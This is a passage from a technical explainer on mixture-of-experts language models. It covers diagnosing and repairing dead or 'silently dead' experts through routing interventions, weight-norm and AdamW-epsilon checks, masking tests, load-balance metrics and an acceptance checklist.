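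Sha also found that shared experts didn't train if all their weights started at exactly zero. This would happen at any numerical precision. In an expert with two matrices, each matrix's gradient contains a factor that is zero when the other matrix and the biases are zero, so neither matrix changes. A replacement expert therefore shouldn't start with all its weights at zero.

### Passing gradients to unselected experts

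The interventions described so far change which expert processes a token. Another approach doesn't change the selection but gives the router information about the experts it didn't select.

*DenseMixer* runs every expert on every token so that the router's gradient includes the unselected ones, but it doesn't update those experts' weights. It can therefore bring back a good expert that the router isn't selecting, though it does little for one whose weights have decayed.

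On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average score on mathematics and coding tests by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on how the model sampled its answers. The method took 1.46 times as much computation and 29% to 33% more time. A test on OLMoE separated the effect of the gradient from that of the extra computation. Ordinary training scored 35.44, running all the experts with the ordinary gradient scored 36.12, and the full method scored 38.35.

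Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the extra computation. They keep a running average of each expert's output over the tokens it has processed. For tokens that the router sends elsewhere, this average stands in for the expert's real output:

average ← β · average + (1 − β) · mean output in this batch

After training on 320 billion tokens, Panda et al.'s 2-billion-parameter model did better on several benchmarks than one with ordinary top-k routing. An earlier version of the work, *Dense Backpropagation Improves Routing for Sparsely-Gated Mixture-of-Experts*, also reports better load balance.

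The running average should help experts that still get occasional tokens more than dead experts, which need it most. A dead expert processes no tokens, so its average stops updating. The average is also the same for every token, so the router can't learn from it which tokens would suit the expert.

The most compute-intensive option is to train every expert on every token and make the model sparse only afterwards, as *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) does. None of these four papers reports an experiment that starts with dead experts and counts how many return.

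### When to intervene

Many idle experts recover unaided. In Zhang's CIFAR-100 runs, 9 to 13 of 16 experts came back while the balance loss stayed on. But experts that start late have less time to become useful, so waiting can reduce the model's final quality. When Jin, Shi and colleagues doubled a layer from 16 to 32 experts after 25%, 50% or 75% of training, the final loss was 1.069, 1.071 and 1.076, respectively. Most of that increase came from delaying the change beyond the halfway point. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that recovery becomes difficult once later layers have stopped depending on a layer's experts, which can happen within a few thousand steps.

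A reasonable rule is to intervene if an expert gets less than about 5% of an even share of tokens for a few thousand steps after the warm-up, and the gap between its router scores and the cut-off for selection isn't shrinking. Nobody has tested this rule. The gap is more informative than the token share, because an expert that gets no tokens but moves closer to the cut-off in each window may recover without help.

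The best remedy depends on the expert's weights. If their norm is close to that of the busy experts' weights, raising the expert's routing bias takes the least effort and is the easiest remedy to undo. If the norm has collapsed, the expert needs new weights, and the replacement method with the best evidence is to copy a busy expert's weights and add noise to both the original and the copy. In either case the balancing method should stay on, because in the only direct ablation, revival stopped without it.

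Saving a checkpoint before the intervention also lets researchers train two copies of the model on the same batches, one with the intervention and one without. The copy without it shows how much of the recovery would have happened anyway. Xu and colleagues used this design in their paired test.

### How to confirm a recovery

A rise in load during the intervention proves little, since the intervention itself delivers the tokens. The test begins when the noise is off and the extra bias is gone:

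1. Count the expert's tokens in separate windows, on the same varied set of texts each time.
2. Require several evaluations in a row above the chosen threshold. Two may be enough for a short experiment like the paired test. For a long run, it is safer to keep checking for at least as long as the intervention lasted.
3. Check that the expert's weights are changing, and that their norm is moving towards that of the busy experts.

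The brief jump in Sha's layer 8 shows why one good evaluation is not enough.

If the model always uses a balancing bias, the size of that bias is the best guide to whether an expert is recovering on its own. When an expert keeps its tokens while its bias falls, the router itself has begun to score it higher. The router's score for an expert is still falling relative to the others if the bias has to keep rising to hold the same load.

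### When pruning is the better choice

Near the end of training, an unused expert may have too little time left to recover, and removing it saves memory. If the router never selects that expert, removing it doesn't change which experts are selected. If the softmax covers all the experts, the remaining experts' probabilities rise slightly, by about 0.01% if the removed expert had a probability of 0.0001.

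Even experts that receive many tokens can sometimes be removed with little effect on performance. In Li and Liu's ordinary fine-tuned model, the experts with the lowest initial scores received about 42% of the routing by the end of fine-tuning. Removing the lower-scoring half at that point changed the average mathematics score by only 0.12 points. A high load alone is therefore a weak reason to keep an expert, although in their tests load was nearly as good as the full score for choosing which experts to replace.

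A small loss on one benchmark doesn't mean that the remaining experts duplicate the removed ones. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) took the experts that two pruning methods had marked for removal and tried to predict each one's output by rescaling the output of a single remaining expert. In a DeepSeek model with half of its experts marked, this worked for 3 of the 832 marked experts under either method. In a second model, Moonlight, it never worked. The same procedure found all 24 copies that the researchers had planted to check it.

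Pruned experts therefore compute something different, even when a particular test doesn't need it. An expert that looks useless on mathematics may matter for a rare language, so pruning decisions should be based on counts that cover everything the model is meant to handle. For experts that do get some tokens, *MoNE* (2025) offers a compromise. It replaces each of the experts whose outputs vary least with a constant equal to that expert's average output.

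Pruning is also the wrong choice early in a long run if the extra capacity was the reason for using so many experts. In *EMO*, the loss took 10,000 steps to recover after each expansion. As a rough guide, replacing a dead expert is worth trying if far more steps than that remain, but with fewer, the new expert would probably still be catching up when training ends.

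## Checking that experts in use do useful work

When tokens are spread evenly across experts, the router is using all of them, but their outputs may still not matter. Silent expert death is when an expert receives tokens but removing it has almost no effect on the model.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found this state in language models with 60 and 180 billion parameters. Their 60-billion-parameter model has 31 mixture layers, each with 768 routed experts and one shared expert. Its router selects eight experts per token, and about 1 billion parameters are active. They balanced the load with a fixed-step bias and trained the model with AdamW on about 280 billion tokens.

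In the lower layers, the routed experts' weight norms grew at first and then shrank, eventually to less than a tenth of their starting values. Training and validation loss kept falling normally, without spikes, and the load measures eventually looked healthy. Yet when the researchers masked every routed expert in an affected layer, the model hardly got worse, because the shared expert was doing whatever work the layer still did. The first mixture layer was affected most, and experts in higher layers kept much healthier norms.

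### Share of output weight

Counting an expert's tokens treats them all alike, but the layer multiplies the expert's output for each token by a routing weight. *PagedWeight* (2026), a paper on compressing experts, defines an expert's routing mass as its total routing weight divided by the total for all experts in the layer.

MaxVio measures how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the mean, as a fraction of the mean. It is usually computed from token counts. In a blog post of July 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues recommended computing it from routing weights instead, because token counts don't show when one expert dominates by weight. Suppose a layer with top-2 routing has four experts, A to D, and each receives 500 of 1,000 tokens. A gets a weight of 0.9 on each of its tokens, and the other selected expert gets 0.1. On the remaining 500 tokens, both selected experts get 0.5. MaxVio is zero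 when computed from token counts. But A has 45% of the total weight, against a mean of 25%, so MaxVio computed from weights is 0.8.

A balancing bias affects which experts are selected but not how their outputs are weighted, so an expert can receive many tokens but little weight. Jin and colleagues found that in some layers of Kimi K3, the bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens and occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th out of 896. Suppose that such an expert has a sigmoid score of 0.02, that the 15 others selected with it score 0.5 each, and that the layer rescales the weights to sum to one. The promoted expert then gets 0.3% of the weight instead of an even 6.25%, although the token still counts fully toward the expert's load.

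An override may make no difference to test results. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) switched off the balancing bias in Kimi-VL, a model that processes images and text. The eight experts that image tokens used most in each layer then received 54% of image routing, up from 27%. The number of experts used exclusively for images fell from 144 to 53, so load balancing had produced most of the apparent image specialists. No test result changed by more than 5 points, which is within the noise for 120 questions.

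Shares of weight only compare the experts in a layer with one another. If all 768 experts shrink together, every share can look normal while the layer contributes almost nothing. It therefore helps to also log the size of the routed experts' combined output relative to the token vector that the layer adds it to.

### Over-specialisation, under-specialisation and the router z-loss

Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish two failures in models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. Over-specialisation is routing collapse. In under-specialisation, every expert gets its fair share of tokens, but many experts respond to similar tokens and add little to what the shared expert already does. With AdamW, early layers were more prone to under-specialisation and later layers to over-specialisation.

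One way to detect under-specialisation is to measure the top-k margin, the difference between the highest logit and the lowest selected one. If the router selects eight experts and this margin is close to zero, it scores all eight almost equally, and the next few experts in the ranking would probably do as well. Experts can be under-specialised even when their weights differ, since random initialisation alone makes weights differ. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (2026) measured the overlap between experts both in their weights and in their outputs for the same tokens, and found that diversity in one didn't lead to diversity in the other.

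The router z-loss affects both failures. For each token it adds

c · (log Σ exp(zᵢ))²

to the training loss, where c is its coefficient and the sum runs over all experts. Its original purpose was numerical stability, because it keeps the logits from growing too large. Li, Jin and colleagues argue that many people mistake it for a balancing tool. The formula shows why that is a mistake. With 512 experts, the penalty is zero if every logit is −6.24, which gives perfectly even probabilities. It is also practically zero if one logit is 0 and all the others are very negative, which gives one expert everything.

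The z-loss's gradient on logit j is 2c · pⱼ · log Σ exp(zᵢ). While the logarithm is positive, the z-loss lowers the logits of the most probable experts most, which flattens the routing. *DTop-p MoE* (2025) found that this kept experts from specialising and dropped the z-loss. Li, Jin and colleagues report that at large coefficients the experts in the last layer collapsed catastrophically, although the z-loss helped the first layers. An average over layers could hide both effects, so anyone who uses a z-loss should check the last layer separately.

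### Weight norms and AdamW's epsilon

Logging expert norms takes little compute, and in the models of Jin and colleagues, a problem was visible in the norms but not in the loss or token counts. The pattern to look for is a norm that keeps falling in one layer while the norms in other layers hold steady.

The decline came from weak gradients combined with weight decay. Adam divides each gradient update by √v + ε, where v is the running average of the squared gradient and ε is a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. In the lower layers, √v fell far below 10⁻⁸, so ε dominated the divisor and the gradient updates became tiny, while weight decay continued at full strength.

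Suppose a weight's gradient has a steady size g but a random sign at every step, so the gradient contains no useful information. Each update then has size ηr, where r = g / (g + ε), and weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of the weight at each step. The weight's typical size settles at r√(η / 2λ). The table uses a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1.

| Gradient size | Typical weight with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Typical weight with ε = 10⁻¹² |
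|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0035 | 0.039 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0004 | 0.038 |

The weights shrink almost to zero with the usual epsilon once the gradients are small enough. With the smaller epsilon, they stay near 0.04, about twice a common initial value, even though the gradients are pure noise.

Jin and colleagues found that lowering AdamW's ε to 10⁻¹² and switching to Muon had similar effects on the norms. Muon also has an ε, but its effect depends on its size relative to the norm of a whole momentum matrix, which is much larger than a typical entry. Jin and colleagues estimate that Muon's usual value of 10⁻⁷ acts on their expert matrices roughly as 10⁻¹¹ would in AdamW. The scaling rules in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* reduce the experts' ε as a model gets wider and deeper, so a value that is harmless in a small test model may be too large in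 the full one.

### Why healthy norms did not make the experts useful

The rescued experts had healthy norms, but results on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly. Hernanz notes that masking these experts still had little effect on the model under Muon. This may be because, as the table above shows, both remedies keep the updates large whether or not the gradients contain anything worth learning. A low norm is therefore a good warning of silent expert death, but a normal norm is little evidence that an expert does useful work.

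Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the first few thousand steps of training, when later layers can learn not to rely on a lower layer's experts. The gradient reaching those experts then shrinks. Balancing the load within a layer doesn't prevent this lock-in between layers.

The remedy is a temporary extra loss. The output of the first mixture layer is connected to the model's language-modelling head, and the layer is trained to predict the next token directly. The later layers can't reduce this loss, so the first mixture layer has to produce useful features itself. Once the later layers start to use those features, the ordinary loss keeps the features useful and the extra loss can be removed.

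In the 180-billion-parameter model, the researchers used the extra loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps, or 3% of training. The loss kept the norms from collapsing and improved both validation loss and load balance. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro. This is the best evidence that silent expert death lowers quality as well as wasting memory. But some of the gain may come from the attention and the shared expert in the lowest layers, because the extra loss trains them too.

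Jin and colleagues report that the router's learning rate, the balancing method, the design of the residual connections and the way the training software handles gradient buffers also changed how the experts learned.

### Masking experts and measuring the loss

Masking is the most direct of these checks. For a whole layer, it works as follows:

1. Measure the loss on a fixed, varied set of texts.
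2. Set the output of all routed experts in one layer to zero. Leave the shared expert and the residual connection in place.
3. Measure the loss again on the same texts.
4. Repeat for every mixture layer, then for all the suspicious layers together.

A rise close to zero means that the trained model doesn't depend on those experts. Useful experts in that layer could still improve the model, as the gains from the temporary loss show. Masking suspicious layers together matters because, when only one is masked, another may make up for it.

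Masking a single expert needs more care because it barely changes the average loss over all tokens. With 768 experts, eight selected per token and even loads, each expert processes about 1% of the tokens. If masking one raises the loss on its tokens by 0.1, the average over all tokens rises by only 0.001. The average loss over the expert's own tokens is therefore a much more sensitive measure.

One way to remove a single expert is to set its output to zero, which measures what the expert contributes. Another is to block its selection so that the router picks the next expert in the ranking. This measures whether another expert can replace it. An expert with a perfect copy in the same layer may contribute a lot but be easy to replace. A third way is to replace the expert's output with its average output, which separates its response to the token from the part of its effect that a fixed vector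 could supply.

Models with similar routing can depend on their experts to very different degrees. With its balancing bias off, Kimi-VL routes image tokens about as narrowly as Gemma-4, and 3.2% of the experts in each model serve only images. When *Lit Up but Not Needed* silenced every expert at the image positions, Gemma-4 lost 25.5 points, while Kimi-VL lost 3.8 with its bias off and 2.0 with it on.

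The result of a masking test can also depend on the text used. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing those used most on a single paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but it rose substantially when the texts included the answers. In those layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon had activated nearly the same experts, but expert use diverged once the model began to answer. A masking test on prompts alone would have made experts that the model needs for its answers look unnecessary.

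### Results by layer

Silent expert death can affect one layer out of dozens, so it barely changes an average over the model. Hernanz collects several cases from technical reports. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first mixture layer received 4.8 times an even share of the tokens early in pre-training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, and the collapse spread through the first three mixture layers until training diverged.

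Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in three released models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, so good benchmark scores evidently don't rule out a wasted layer. In Qwen3.8-Max, two large blocks of layers also resembled each other, which suggests that its developers may have copied or extended layers.

For each check, a plot with one line per layer is better than a single number. It is especially important to check early layers for falling norms and small top-k margins, and late layers for a few experts that receive most of the output weight.

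### Does more even use improve results?

Load balance is easy to measure, but its effect on accuracy depends on what the experts learn. The gradient-aligned routing of Li, Du and colleagues is a useful comparison because it rewards the router for grouping examples with similar gradients, not for spreading them evenly across experts.

The method takes small groups of training examples and computes the gradient gₘ that each group m produces. If pₘₖ is the probability that the router gives to expert k for group m, the router earns a reward of

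Σₖ ‖Σₘ pₘₖ gₘ‖² / Σₘ pₘₖ

Suppose three gradients have length 1, the first two have an inner product of 0.9, and the other two pairs each have 0.2. Putting the first two in one expert and the third in another gives a total reward of 2.9, while grouping the third with either of the first two gives 2.2. Dividing by the number of examples in each expert keeps an expert from scoring higher per example just because it receives more of them. In a short ablation, accuracy was 78.97% without the reward, 79.39% with the reward but without the division, and 79.87% with the full formula.

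The table shows results for the five mixtures of text-classification tasks, averaged over two models with frozen pre-trained weights. The runs used eight experts and top-4 routing. Purity measures the degree to which each expert's gradients come from a single task.

| Method | Accuracy | Experts with at least half an even load | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 52% | 44% |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.0% | 62% | 56% |
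| Switch balancing loss | 75.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Direct load penalty | 75.6% | 73% | 44% |
| Penalty on conflicting gradients | 74.4% | 97% | 42% |
| Conflict and load penalties together | 74.1% | 95% | 41% |

The two methods that used experts most evenly had the lowest accuracy. Gradient-aligned routing beat the task loss alone by 0.66 to 1.53 points here (95% interval), and by 0.70 to 1.43 points with a fully trainable model.

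Top-1 routing trained with the task loss alone concentrated on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs, compared with one of 25 for gradient-aligned routing, but accuracy differed by only 1.06 points. Collapse had little effect in this setting because most of the performance came from the pre-trained model. Nobody has tested gradient-aligned routing in large-scale pre-training, where the experts have to learn much more.

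Hussamuddin and Fayyaz's emotion classifier, which takes text, speech and motion capture as input, is a more extreme case. Letting the three kinds of input exchange information before reaching the router raised the effective number of experts per input from 1.88 to 3.25 out of seven, and different emotions began to use different experts. But average accuracy over six runs rose only from 66.5% to 67.8%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −4.7 to +7.3 points. They could measure routing in three runs of the original design, and the most collapsed of these was the most accurate, at 71.6%.

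The researchers had fewer than 4,000 training examples, and suggest that spreading these over more experts left each expert with too little to learn from. The study shows that a large change in routing can fail to bring a visible gain. It does not show that diversity is useless, because the interval is too wide to rule out a benefit of several points.

The evidence from language-model pre-training is more favourable. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained 98 small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so they knew a good division of the tokens in advance. They measured utilisation by capping each expert's share of the load at an even share, then adding up the capped shares. The earlier example of 600, 250, 100 and 50 tokens over eight experts has a utilisation of 0.4. They measured specialisation by the extent to which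 each expert's tokens came from one language. Models with both high utilisation and high specialisation had the lowest validation loss.

They then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data. All reached a utilisation of about 0.96, but balancing the load over 64 sequences gave a clearly lower loss than balancing it over four. Once all the experts are in use, further gains therefore depend on how the router divides the tokens among them. Dropping tokens from overloaded experts hindered these gains by preventing specialisation.

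### Standing committees and the geometry of token vectors

Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied routing in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using MMLU questions grouped into nine subject areas. They found a "Standing Committee" of experts that ranked near the top in almost every area, whereas one might expect specialised experts to differ between subjects. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. In one layer of Qwen3, five of 128 experts received 67%.

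They conclude that balancing losses may work against a structure that models naturally develop, but the evidence for that is weak. By default, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and the ends of multiple-choice questions may look similar whatever the subject. The committee's membership also depended on the analysis. In OLMoE, only 39% of its members remained when the researchers considered the top six experts instead of the top eight. They didn't remove any committee members, so the study doesn't show how much the models depend on them.

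Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation for why the same experts may be used across many subjects, without assuming that routing favours a committee. Tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, so if vectors from many subjects share a direction, the same experts will rank highly for all of those subjects. Specialisation then reflects how the rest of the network arranges its token vectors and needn't follow the categories people use.

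Their experiments support this: across five models, texts with more similar vectors used more similar experts. They also ran solutions to competition problems, written by language models, through three mixture models. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, and solutions to different problems by the same writer overlapped about as much. An expert without a recognisable subject may therefore still be useful, and an expert that seems to handle mathematics may be responding to a style of writing.

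Subject labels also don't show whether the router picks the best experts for a token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the router's selection in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 sampled alternatives with the same number of experts, scoring each by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct solution to a mathematics problem. On tokens that the alternatives predicted with high confidence, the router's selection was the best of the 33 in 51.9% of cases. On the hardest 6.9% of tokens, it was the best in only 0.8%, below the 3% expected by chance. The best alternative gave the correct token an average probability of 60.6%, compared with 40.2% for the router's selection.

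Part of that gap comes from choosing the best of 32 attempts after seeing the results, which will usually beat a single attempt. But retraining only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, shifted results on competition mathematics in two models. Those models evidently already had some useful experts that the router wasn't selecting.

### An acceptance checklist

The thresholds below are starting points that nobody has tested as a set. The checks should start within the first 5,000 steps, while the lower layers can still recover.

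1. **Tokens.** Count them for each layer over separate windows of training. No expert should stay below 5% of an even share.
2. **Output weight.** Compute MaxVio from both counts and weights. Investigate any layer where the version based on weights is much higher.
3. **Bias.** Repeat the selection without the balancing bias and record how many choices change. If most do, mask the promoted experts to see whether they contribute anything.
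4. **Norms.** Investigate a layer if its routed experts' norms keep falling or are below a third of the median layer's.
5. **Masking.** Silence the routed experts one layer at a time, on prompts and on generated answers. A layer fails if the loss doesn't rise consistently across different sets of text.
6. **Task results.** Compare a repaired model with the unrepaired one on the tasks it is meant for, over several seeds if possible. If a layer keeps failing, try an ordinary dense network in its place.
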